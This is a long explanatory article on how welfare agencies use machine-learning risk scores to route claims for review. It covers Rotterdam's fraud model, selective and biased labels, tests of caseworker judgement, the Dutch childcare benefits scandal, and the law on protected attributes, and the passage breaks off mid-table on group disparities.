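Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the benefit rules. The model ranked about 30,000 people, and those in the top 10% could be investigated. Some had to provide bank statements, and others had investigators in their homes counting toothbrushes.

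Caseworkers' subjective assessments of matters such as a person's appearance, attitude and ability to influence others made up 54 of the model's 315 inputs (17%), according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the inputs also included perseverance and the ability to cope with pressure and setbacks.

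The city's software stored anything caseworkers wrote in the general comments field as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

To see how personal details affected the ranking, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his details step by step. A higher ranking means higher risk.

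| Change | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 16,815 |
| He is a migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 20,211 |
| He shares a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood | 25,456 |
| His caseworker doubts that he will find a job in Rotterdam | 28,746 |

Everyone above position 27,000 was at risk of investigation, so in this example the caseworker's doubt moved the man into that group. The positions are approximate because the reporters simulated the list from the average and spread of scores that the city gave them. The model also combined 500 decision trees, so the effect of one input depended on the others.

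Doubt about someone's job prospects is not evidence that they broke any rules. Van Schie and colleagues point out that almost none of the inputs had a direct causal link to fraud. The obvious ones, such as how much benefit a person had received and whether they were entitled to it, were missing.

People also judge the same case differently. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) used data in which three radiologists checked the same 148 chest X-rays for a partly or completely collapsed lung. The published rates imply that one reported it in 99 X-rays, another in 113 and the third in 133. If caseworkers differ as much in how readily they express doubt, a claimant's score will depend partly on who interviewed her.

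Missing judgements can affect scores too. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to receive comments in fields such as attitude, and that this slightly raised the score of its migrant profile. A blank can mean that the caseworker had no concerns, that the interview was too short to form a view, or that there was no interview. Claimants whom caseworkers find hard to talk to may have thin files and more blanks, so the judgement may be missing in cases where the rule has little other information to use.

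Judgements can also contain information that the agency meant to exclude. In Rotterdam, caseworkers often thought that people who had not met the Dutch language requirement were unlikely to find a job quickly. If a developer deleted the language fields, the job forecasts would therefore still contain some of the same information.

### How unreviewed errors become "correct" labels

Rotterdam's training labels also came from an unrepresentative sample. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some at random and others because of anonymous tips or themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one area. About half of these people had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative group would have included about 880.

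These are selective labels, which exist only for cases that an earlier decision allowed someone to observe or check. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have returned for the hearing.

The agency's archive has a similar gap, which is easy to overlook because every claim seems to have a label. Suppose reviewers check 500 of a day's 10,000 claims and find 100 errors. If 3% of the other 9,500 decisions are wrong, the archive stores those 285 errors as correct decisions. The error rate in the archive then appears to be 1%, when the true rate is 3.85%.

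The next table divides the same claims by type. The old rule sent many self-employment claims to review and very few housing claims.

| Type of claim | Claims | Reviewed | Errors found | Errors missed | Error rate in the archive | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 1,000 | 450 | 90 | 33 | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Housing | 500 | 10 | 3 | 147 | 0.6% | 30.0% |
| All others | 8,500 | 40 | 7 | 105 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

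A rule trained on this archive would treat self-employment claims as 15 times as risky as housing claims, although housing claims are more than twice as likely to contain an error. It would send even fewer housing claims to review, so the next archive would contain even fewer housing errors, and each round of retraining would seem to confirm the old rule's choices.

Training only on the 500 reviewed claims does not solve the problem. The "all others" group would then appear to have an error rate of 17.5% (7 in 40), because the old rule picked the most doubtful claims in that group for review. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this kind of retraining for decisions such as loans, where the lender sees repayment outcomes only for applicants its model accepted. Training on those applicants alone can lead the lender to optimize for the wrong goal.

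Selective labels also distort tests of a new rule. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve. If a new rule sent all 500 housing claims to review, it would catch 150 errors, but in a test on the archive only three would count as catches and the rest would count as false alarms.

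### Reviewing a random sample

The agency can fill the gap by choosing some claims for review at random. Suppose it uses 100 of its 500 daily review places this way for 20 working days. The 2,000 sampled claims should include about 100 housing claims, of which about 30 will contain errors. Allowing for chance, the true error rate for housing claims would then probably be between 21% and 39%, far above the 7% break-even point. When the agency retrains the rule, it should count each sampled claim as 100 claims, because it sampled one claim in 100.

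The agency now finds about four errors a day with those 100 places instead of about 20, so over 20 days it misses about 320 errors it would otherwise have caught. But even if it then simply gave all 500 places to housing claims, it would find 150 errors a day instead of 100 and make up the loss within seven working days.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar mix for checking labels that an AI model has assigned to records. A person reads every record that the model flags or finds ambiguous, every record where another field disagrees with the model, and a random sample of the rest. The common practice of checking only the flagged records cannot show what the model failed to flag. The random sample also has to be large enough. In one simulation, a pilot check of 400 records found only four missed cases, which was too few for the method to produce a verdict.

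Statistical corrections can sometimes replace a random sample, but they need assumptions about how people chose the cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that precise estimates are possible if the recorded information fully explains the selection and every type of case had some chance of selection. Random selection meets both conditions by design. If caseworkers instead picked claims because of something they heard on the phone and never wrote down, the records may only be enough to narrow the estimate to a range.

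Courts can hardly release defendants at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* instead uses a method called contraction, which relies on differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to keep in jail. The court knows what happened after the remaining 80 were released, so researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 80. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases.

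Another proposal, from *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), is to fill in some of the missing labels using decisions on which experts consistently agree. If every caseworker passes a certain type of claim without a check, the agency would label those claims correct. This makes sense if the agreement comes from expertise. But caseworkers could also agree because they all trust housing claims for the same bad reason, and the agency would then have 147 wrong labels.

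### When a predictive feature makes a rule worse

Even if reviewers checked every claim, their verdicts would only be a proxy for the truth, because reviewers make mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern, the labels are biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can then improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the truth.

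Their main example is a model that helps judges estimate who will commit another crime. Its developers can observe only arrests. Suppose two people have equally long arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed area, and where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit. The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests would still give that person a higher risk score, because heavy policing also makes another arrest more likely.

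Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers should drop a feature if, given the other features, it has no correlation with the truth or its correlations with the label and the truth have opposite signs. The proof uses squared error and applies when the model adds a fixed multiple of the feature to its prediction.

Suppose the agency has 2,000 refusals whose inputs are identical, except that half of the files contain a note about a phone call with the claimant. The calls cleared up some mistakes, so refusals with a note are wrong less often. But past reviewers took the notes as a sign of trouble and overturned more of those refusals.

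| | 1,000 refusals with a note | 1,000 refusals without a note |
|---|---|---|
| Past reviewers overturned the refusal (label) | 12% | 8% |
| The refusal was wrong (truth) | 6% | 10% |
| Prediction of a rule that uses the note | 12% | 8% |
| Prediction of a rule that ignores the note | 10% | 10% |

Refusals with the note are overturned more often but are wrong less often, so the agency should drop the note as an input. The average squared gap between the prediction and the true error rate is 0.0020 with the note and 0.0008 without it. If reviewers can check 1,000 of these refusals, a rule that uses the note will select the 1,000 files that have one, which contain 60 errors. A rule without the note has to select files at random, and those will contain about 80 errors.

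A feature isn't worth keeping just because its association with reviewers' decisions has the same sign as its association with actual errors. Reviewers overturned refusals with a note 4 percentage points more often than those without one. With labels like these, using the note reduces squared error only if refusals with a note have a true error rate that is higher by more than 2 points, which is half the difference in overturn rates.

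The agency can calculate the first row of the table from its archive, but it has to estimate or assume the second. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone cannot reveal label bias and detecting it almost always requires experts in the field. The agency could have two experienced caseworkers re-examine a random sample of the refusals with complete documents, without seeing the earlier verdicts. A few hundred cases may be enough to test whether a feature helps, though perhaps too few to train a new rule.

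If nobody can establish the truth, developers can test a range of assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 people arrested for serious crimes, including later arrests, but no record of who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending. Ignoring the area where people were arrested gave a better ranking if those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, it was better to use the area. The arrest data alone could not show which was true.

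A second test, which used synthetic versions of real patient records, measured the true outcome more directly. The models were meant to find patients who needed extra care, but they learned to predict future medical costs. One model used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographic data. The smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the care programme had.

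### Testing whether a judgement adds information

A subjective judgement can still contain useful information that the other inputs lack. For example, doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to assess the risk to patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The score uses nine facts about the patient, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make the bleeding worse. An emergency doctor can ask about blood thinners and consider the answer when judging the risk.

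Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested whether doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 such patients contained information beyond those nine facts. The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who have the same nine values.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the wrong decisions across all pairs.
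3. Repeat the second step 1,000 times. If the doctors' real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctors probably used other information.

Suppose two patients have identical values for every input to the score. The doctor admits one, who then needs urgent treatment, and discharges the other, who recovers at home. Swapping these decisions would make both wrong. If doctors had no extra information, swaps would reduce errors as often as they increased them. Among 1,000 pairs with identical values, a swap would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. With 100 pairs, the counts were five and one, a difference that could be due to chance.

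The doctors provided this information even though they were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55%. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%, and would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. An agency that compared only overall accuracy could discard a useful judgement.

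However, swaps made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, so the evidence comes from only the other 44. The test does not show what the doctors knew, and it works poorly when there are too many inputs to find close matches. Selective labels were less of a problem here than in most settings, because other specialists usually decided on urgent treatment and the researchers could see which discharged patients returned within 30 days.

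In their later study, Alur and colleagues look for cases that models cannot tell apart and use human judgement only on those. In a set of 500 X-rays, the 148 on which the radiologists disagreed were such a group. All eight models in the study reported a collapsed lung in every one of them. The published rates imply that 42 of these patients did not have a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42, so the radiologist's reading contained information that the models' answers did not.

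The same radiologist missed 17 of the 106 collapsed lungs in the group, all of which the models caught. Replacing the models' answers with the radiologist's would therefore raise the number of correct results from 106 to 107, but the change would be for the worse if missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm. The "truth" in this study was also a human judgement, the majority vote of five other radiologists.

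Shah and colleagues tested how much this gap between information and better decisions matters when reviewers are scarce. Using 500 chest X-rays, a ready-made model and five radiologists, they compared ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should read. The table shows the results when both kinds of mistake counted equally and radiologists could read 10% of the X-rays.

| How the rule chooses X-rays | Additional correct decisions per 1,000 X-rays |
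|---|---|
| At random | 39 |
| Where the radiologist's reading should be most informative | 46 |
| Where the model is closest to changing its decision | 74 |
| Where the reading should improve the decision most | 88 |

Choosing the X-rays on which radiologists were expected to add the most information was only slightly better than choosing at random. In another test, wrongly treating a healthy patient counted as five times as bad as missing a sick one. In that test, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 97.4% of cases, even among those where the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

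The same applies to a caseworker's note in a routing rule. A note that raises the estimated chance of error from 1% to 3% is informative, but the claim is still below the 7% break-even point, whereas a note that raises the chance from 5% to 12% makes the claim worth reviewing. The agency can measure how much the note improves the rule by adding it to a rule trained on randomly reviewed claims and counting how many more errors the rule finds with the same 500 review places.

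A judgement is more likely to pass this test if caseworkers answer a specific question about every claim before the rule runs. "Could you confirm the claimant's hours with the employer?" is better than a box for general comments. The form should distinguish "no" from "not asked", and two caseworkers who assess the same claimant should usually give the same answer. If the useful part is a plain fact, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, the organisation can record it in a separate field and leave the judgement out of the rule. A reviewer can still read the full note, which contains much more than the 1 or 0 that Rotterdam's model received.

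## Protected attributes as inputs

A caseworker's note can hint at a claimant's ethnicity or state of health. The agency may also hold such traits in fields of their own, and it has to decide whether the routing rule may read them. The argument for keeping them out has four premises:

1. A rule that uses the trait treats people differently because of it.
2. The difference puts some of them at a disadvantage.
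3. No sufficient justification exists for that disadvantage.
4. Removing the field removes the wrong.

If the first three premises are true, the agency should exclude the field. Exclusion is enough only if the fourth is also true.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch government reimburses parents for part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes, and pays the money in advance. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a risk classification model to choose applications for manual review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mainly from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority:

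1. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the tax authority had classified as correct or incorrect.
2. The model checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and added points for those that applied. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people who were not Dutch citizens received higher scores.
3. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically.
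4. It suspended payments to the families with the highest scores and gave their files to civil servants.
5. The civil servants, who were not told why an application had a high score, could label it fraudulent.

Without a reason for the score, the civil servant had to look for any fault at all rather than check a specific problem, such as two conflicting income figures. The rules made a fault easy to find, since a missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything a family had received. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

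Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, so at least 97% of the people they investigated were not part of the alert.

The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once, and some lost their homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called their treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned a month later. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Amnesty International does not attribute all this harm to the model, because the recovery rules were just as harsh for families officials had selected in other ways.

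The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority in December 2021 for processing applicants' data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the House of Representatives' report on a later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, also examined the use of discriminatory risk profiles. It found that politicians and the media often associated fraud with deliberate abuse by "foreigners", although many cases were mistakes or administrative errors.

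### What the odds ratios measure

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) analysed data on everyone who received the childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. According to an article published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Institute calculated the odds of selection for people of foreign descent and for people of Dutch descent by dividing the number selected in each group by the number not selected. The odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the second group's.

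| Process | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection for a high benefit | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF, a fraud investigation programme | 16.10 | Cancelled |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reports that people of foreign descent were "eight times more likely" to be selected. With an odds ratio of 8.39, that is about right only if selection was rare. If the model selected 1% of people of Dutch descent, the ratio implies that it selected 7.8% of people of foreign descent, or 7.8 times the rate. If it selected 10%, the ratio implies 48%, or 4.8 times the rate. The article also reports a much smaller average difference, of up to two times, across all kinds of supervision.

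The ratios also do not isolate the effect of the citizenship field. They compare people by descent, and many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, who got no extra points from that field. They also do not adjust for income or the size of the benefit. This matters because the rule in the second row of the table had an odds ratio of 3.52 in 2018 even though it selected people by benefit amount, not nationality. It treated the largest benefits as the riskiest, and low-income families were entitled to the largest benefits.

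The Institute concluded that the figures created a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The tax authority then had to prove in each complaint that it had not discriminated. Since 2023 the Institute has ruled on dozens of these complaints, including cases of direct and indirect discrimination.

### Different treatment and disadvantage

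The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International replied that a model distinguishes by nationality if a yes/no answer about citizenship affects the score, even if it does not distinguish Ghanaians from Germans.

A simple calculation supports Amnesty International's position. Suppose a model sends applications with at least 60 points to review and adds 8 points if the applicant is not a citizen. Two applicants, one of them a citizen, each have 55 points from everything else. The citizen stays at 55 and is paid without review, while the non-citizen reaches 63 and is sent to review. If both had 30 points from everything else, neither would be reviewed. Citizenship therefore determines who is reviewed only among applicants near the threshold.

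Who the different treatment disadvantages depends on what review involves. In the Dutch case, people selected for review faced suspicion and suspended payments. If the agency uses review to catch wrongful refusals, the disadvantage falls on people whose cases are not reviewed. Suppose it gives women's refusals extra points, and all 500 review places are full. Each woman who gets a place because of the extra points displaces someone else, who may lose the chance to have a wrong refusal corrected. In either case, a rule that uses a trait to allocate scarce review places will disadvantage somebody.

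### Accuracy as a justification

An agency might justify using a protected attribute by saying that it makes the scores more accurate. This can be true, and leaving the attribute out can even harm the group its exclusion is meant to protect.

Suppose the system refuses 1,000 claims from people with gaps in their work records, and all the claims have the same score. It wrongly refuses about 20% of the 200 disabled claimants, because it treats their absences from work as unexplained, and about 3% of the other 800. That makes 64 errors, or 6.4%, which is below the 7% break-even point, so a rule that ignores disability reviews none of the claims and leaves 40 disabled claimants wrongly refused. A rule that used disability would review the 200 disabled claimants' claims and gain an average of 52 euros per review.

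The agency should first look for the fact that explains the difference. It could ask every employer whether it had approved the absence. The routing rule could then send refusals with an approved absence to a caseworker, whether or not the claimant is disabled. This would be more precise than using disability, since some disabled people have no such absences and some people who aren't disabled do. If the agency can't find such a fact, it has to choose between a less accurate rule and one that treats people differently because of disability.

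The accuracy argument is weaker when review means scrutiny. Even if 6% of non-citizens' applications contained errors and 4% of citizens' did, 94% of the non-citizens would face extra suspicion because of other people's errors. The difference in error rates may also result from how past checks were done. The Dutch model learned from applications that the tax authority had marked as incorrect, so its labels would be biased if officials had searched non-citizens' files more thoroughly.

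Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and argues that risk profiling would discriminate even with flawless data, because the choice of what to predict can itself single out marginalized people. The rule about high benefits, for example, could have accurately identified where large overpayments were possible and still have put the poorest families under the most scrutiny. But this argument does not cover every routing signal, because Amnesty International's definition of risk profiling contrasts group probabilities with individual behaviour that concretely indicates fraud. A conflict between a claimant's payslip and payroll record is evidence about that claimant's case.

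The law can also make nationality relevant. If people of some nationalities need a residence permit to qualify for a benefit, the agency has to read the nationality field to apply the rule. It can then send a claim to a caseworker because a required permit is missing, which is different from treating foreign nationality as a sign of dishonesty.

### Proxies for a deleted field

The least secure of the four premises is that removing the field removes the wrong, because other inputs can carry the same information. Suppose 500 of the agency's 10,000 daily claimants are not citizens. Of these, 300 live in one district, along with 200 claimants who are citizens. In the archive, 10% of non-citizens' claims are labelled "needed review", compared with 3% of citizens' claims.

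| Input to the rule | Groups it can tell apart | Claims above 7% | Non-citizens reviewed | Citizens reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Non-citizens 10%, citizens 3% | 500 non-citizens | 500 (100%) | 0 |
| District only | This district 7.2%, elsewhere 3.1% | 500 residents of the district | 300 (60%) | 200 (2%) |

Deleting the citizenship field means that the 200 non-citizens who live elsewhere are no longer reviewed. The other 300 are still reviewed, and so are their 200 neighbours who are citizens. The odds of being reviewed are still about 70 times higher for non-citizens than for citizens. If the 10% error rate in the archive resulted from past suspicion, and the true rate is 3% for everyone, none of these 500 reviews is worth doing under either rule.

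Dutch agencies have repeatedly had this problem, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate found that OxRec contained proxies that could lead to indirect discrimination against people with a migration background, and that the service had not justified their use. The service, which had received warnings in 2020, stopped using OxRec immediately after the inspection.

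Deleting a field also does not stop officials from selecting people by origin themselves. Amnesty International reports that tax officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest" and selected them manually. People from the Dutch Caribbean generally have Dutch nationality, so the citizenship field would not have added points to their scores.

The agency can test for proxies by training a separate model to predict the trait from the routing rule's other inputs. If the model succeeds, those inputs contain the information the agency meant to exclude. The agency can then use its random sample of reviewed claims to check whether each suspect input improves the prediction of errors when added to the others. If district does not, the agency can remove it. An input such as irregular income may be linked both to the trait and to real errors, so removing every correlated input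 would leave the rule with very little to use.

Excluding the trait therefore ends its direct use, which is itself wrong if the other three premises hold, but the group may still be disadvantaged.

### Routing, thresholds and audits

An organisation can use a protected attribute in three ways, and the argument for exclusion does not apply equally to all of them.

| Use | Who reads the trait, and when | Example |
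|---|---|---|
| To route | The rule, when it scores a case | Non-citizens get 8 extra points |
| To set thresholds | The rule, after it scores a case | Women's refusals go to review at a 5% chance of error, men's at 7% |
| To audit | An auditor, after routing | Every month, the auditor compares missed errors by sex |

Separate thresholds can correct for a score that is too low for one group. If refusals given to women with a score of 5% are wrong 7% of the time, a lower threshold for women would send the right ones to review without retraining. But a man and a woman who both score 6% would be treated differently because of their sex, so the objection to using the trait in the score also applies here. It would be better to find out why the score is too low for women and add the missing fact for everyone.

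An audit may lead the agency to drop an input or recalibrate a score, but the new rule applies to all claimants, so the agency doesn't treat any individual case differently because of the trait. An audit also answers the objection that nobody can measure bias without data on the trait. The Institute could calculate its odds ratios only because the tax authority held data from which people's descent could be identified. Even so, the administrative process for the first set of data took about five months, and analysts had to work inside the tax authority's systems to protect privacy. If an agency deletes a trait from all its records, it may be impossible to show that its rule discriminates.

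The agency can keep the trait in a separate database that the routing rule cannot read. The Dutch commission supports collecting such data to reduce inequality if people explicitly consent. It cites European guidelines that recommend letting people state their own ethnicity voluntarily. Voluntary collection protects people's control over their data, but those who trust the agency least may be the least willing to answer, so the audit could miss the people most affected.

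Error rates are also harder to estimate for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of a random sample of 2,000 claims, the auditor has only 100 of its claims. If four of them contain errors, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 2% to nearly 10%. The agency may have to combine several months of samples before it can tell whether the rule misses more errors in that group.

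### A hiring study that changes the trait

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, from August 2026, uses protected attributes to find individual decisions that those attributes may have changed. The method scores a candidate, replaces the candidate's protected traits with those of the group that gets favourable results more often, and scores the candidate again. The study calls a rejected applicant "harmed" if the new score is high enough to advance, as it was for one applicant whose score rose from 28.1 to 66.3.

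Both tests used real data from outside hiring. The main test used American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application, and the second used the COMPAS data on defendants. The author, Jay Barach, also trained the scoring models and deliberately gave them protected traits as inputs, including sex, race and an indicator of age over 40 in the census test. The results therefore show how the method works on a system known to use these traits, but they do not show how often employers' systems discriminate.

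In the census test, about 132 of 14,653 decisions (0.9%) were harmed. The study ranked decisions by how far the score moved, then counted how many of the 132 were in the part of the list that people could review.

| How the study chose the 5% of decisions to review | Harmed candidates found |
|---|---|
| By the change in score | 55% |
| By membership of a disadvantaged group | 6% |
| At random | 6% |

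Reviewing 5% of decisions means reading about 733 files to find about 73 harmed candidates. The first 1% of decisions contained half of the harmed candidates, but finding 80% of them would require reviewing 34% of all decisions.

The comparison with random review is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study has no independent measure of harm. It defines a harmed candidate as someone who was rejected but would advance if the traits changed, which the method already calculates for every candidate. An employer could therefore find all 132 harmed candidates by reviewing only the rejections that would change, which are 0.9% of decisions. The 55% measures how well the size of the change ranks these cases, not how well the method detects independently confirmed discrimination.

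Reviewing people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group found no more harmed candidates than random selection. How close a score was to the cut-off, a signal that doesn't use the traits, had an AUROC of 0.883 for identifying decisions that the traits had changed in either direction, compared with 0.963 for the new method and 0.672 for group membership. Reviewing low-confidence decisions can therefore find many of these cases, although low confidence doesn't show that a trait was the cause.

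If an employer discovers that its scoring model uses sex and race, it should remove them before paying people to review the results. The method would then find no changed decisions unless the employer also gave it a list of proxies to alter. In the study, women's selection rate was initially 7.8% of men's. Reversing every decision that the traits had changed raised this to 44.9%, still well below the 80% benchmark that American regulators use. The study attributes the remaining gap to proxies such as education and working hours, which are correlated with the protected traits.

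One version of the method checks decisions as they happen and sends some to a human reviewer, so its routing rule uses the protected attribute as an input. Checking a batch of past decisions is closer to an audit, at least until the employer uses the results to choose which candidates get a second look.

### The law on using protected attributes

Data protection law and discrimination law restrict these uses separately, so an agency has to satisfy both. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The categories are:

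- health
- a person's race or ethnicity
- sexual orientation and sex life
- religion and philosophical beliefs
- political views
- membership of a trade union
- genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone

Sex, age and nationality are not among the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, but using them can still be unlawful. Article 9 can also cover proxies, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it applies to data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait.

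In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic, such as race, which includes nationality. Direct age discrimination can be justified if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but the Act has no such general defence for race or sex. It has specific exceptions, for example where other legislation requires a distinction by nationality. A routing rule like the Dutch one would therefore be very hard to defend, however accurate it was.

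Extra checks alone can amount to direct discrimination, as a British case from before the Act shows. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that immigration officers at Prague airport had directly discriminated against Roma travellers by questioning them more suspiciously than others. The treatment was unlawful even though the officers had reason to expect more asylum claims from Roma.

Disability is different because, under the Equality Act, treating disabled people more favourably is not direct discrimination against people who are not disabled. An agency could therefore give refusals of disabled people's claims an extra check without breaking the rule against direct discrimination, but it would still need a lawful basis for using their health data.

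The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. This permission does not cover measures or decisions about a particular person, so it allows a monthly audit but not a rule that picks claims for review by ethnicity.

The EU AI Act has its own permission for using sensitive data to correct bias, but it does not extend to making ethnicity a routine input to a routing rule. The original Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations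 that use high-risk systems and to AI systems outside that category. The resulting amendments came into force in July 2026, so an agency planning a bias audit should check the amended text for the conditions that apply.

### The Dutch call to stop profiling

The Dutch state commission reported on 7 May 2026. The government had asked it whether to ban the use of ethnicity to fight fraud, and whether profiles could use race and nationality only to protect or support people. The commission found that the law already leaves very little room for such uses. The law prohibits profiles that directly distinguish by race, and it allows profiles to distinguish by nationality only where nationality is legally decisive or the profile passes a very strict test of justification.

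The commission also called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling as a whole, not just its use of protected fields, because historical data can reproduce past discrimination and agencies have often failed to show that profiling works. It recommended checking people at random or checking everyone instead. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to show in advance that the profiling has no discriminatory effects and to keep monitoring the results.

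Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research shows random sampling is at least as effective as profiling. That may be true of the profiles the Dutch government has used, but not of every possible rule. In the agency's example, 500 random checks find 20 errors, while 500 checks selected by a rule find 100 if 20% of the selected cases contain errors. An agency can claim that advantage only if it has tested its rule against a random sample. Random selection also spares people from wondering whether they were checked because of their surname.

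The commission was mainly concerned with profiles that select people for checks on fraud or crime. Its objections are weaker for a rule that holds a doubtful refusal so that a caseworker can correct it, especially if the rule relies on conflicts in the claimant's own documents. The rule can still protect some groups less than others, so it needs the same monitoring.

The government was still planning its reply in October 2026, according to the Dutch interior ministry's progress letter to parliament, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026). Experts drafting a Dutch standard for profiling algorithms also disagree about proxies. Most of them accept that an agency might be able to justify an indirect distinction by race. Amnesty International and two other organisations in the group argue that no government risk profile can meet the test for justification in practice.

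## How the remaining signals spread review across groups

A routing rule can disadvantage a group indirectly even if the agency deletes every protected attribute and obvious proxy. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 daily claims come from members of an ethnic minority. Many of them work irregular hours for several employers, so their records conflict more often and the system makes more mistakes on their claims. The rule uses only confidence and evidence consistency, but both tend to be lower for this group's claims.

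### Three measures that disagree

An auditor with separate data on ethnicity can compare, across groups, the share of claims that people review, the share of errors that the rule misses, and the accuracy of the decisions left automated. The table assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

| | Minority | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors by the system | 160 (8%) | 240 (3%) |
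| Claims reviewed | 250 (12.5%) | 250 (3.1%) |
| Errors caught | 60 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 100 (62.5%) | 200 (83.3%) |
| Accuracy on claims left automated | 94.3% | 97.4% |

Minority claimants are four times as likely to have their claims reviewed, which is bad for them if a review is a fraud investigation. If review protects claimants, other claimants are worse off by the second measure, because the rule misses five in six of the errors made about them. Minority claimants are worse off by the third measure, because 5.7% of their unreviewed decisions are wrong, compared with 2.6% for other claimants.

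The agency can't equalize all three measures while the system's error rates differ, because

error rate on automated claims = group's error rate × share of errors missed ÷ (1 − share of claims reviewed).

If the agency reviewed the same share of both groups and missed the same share of their errors, unreviewed minority claims would still be wrong 2.7 times as often (8% ÷ 3%).

### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

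Sending more low-confidence cases to people usually raises the accuracy of the decisions left automated. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this practice can widen the gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for the group the system serves worst.

They explain this with a signed confidence score, which they call the margin. (The gap between the two most likely answers is a different measure with the same name.) The score is positive when the system is right, negative when it is wrong, and further from zero when the system is more confident. In a task with two answers, a score of 1 or −1 corresponds to about 88% confidence. With a threshold of 1, a person reviews every case between −1 and 1, which leaves the confident right answers at one end of the distribution and the confident wrong answers at the other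 to be automated.

The next table shows what happens to three groups whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Group's average score | Accuracy with no review | Share left automated at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy on that share |
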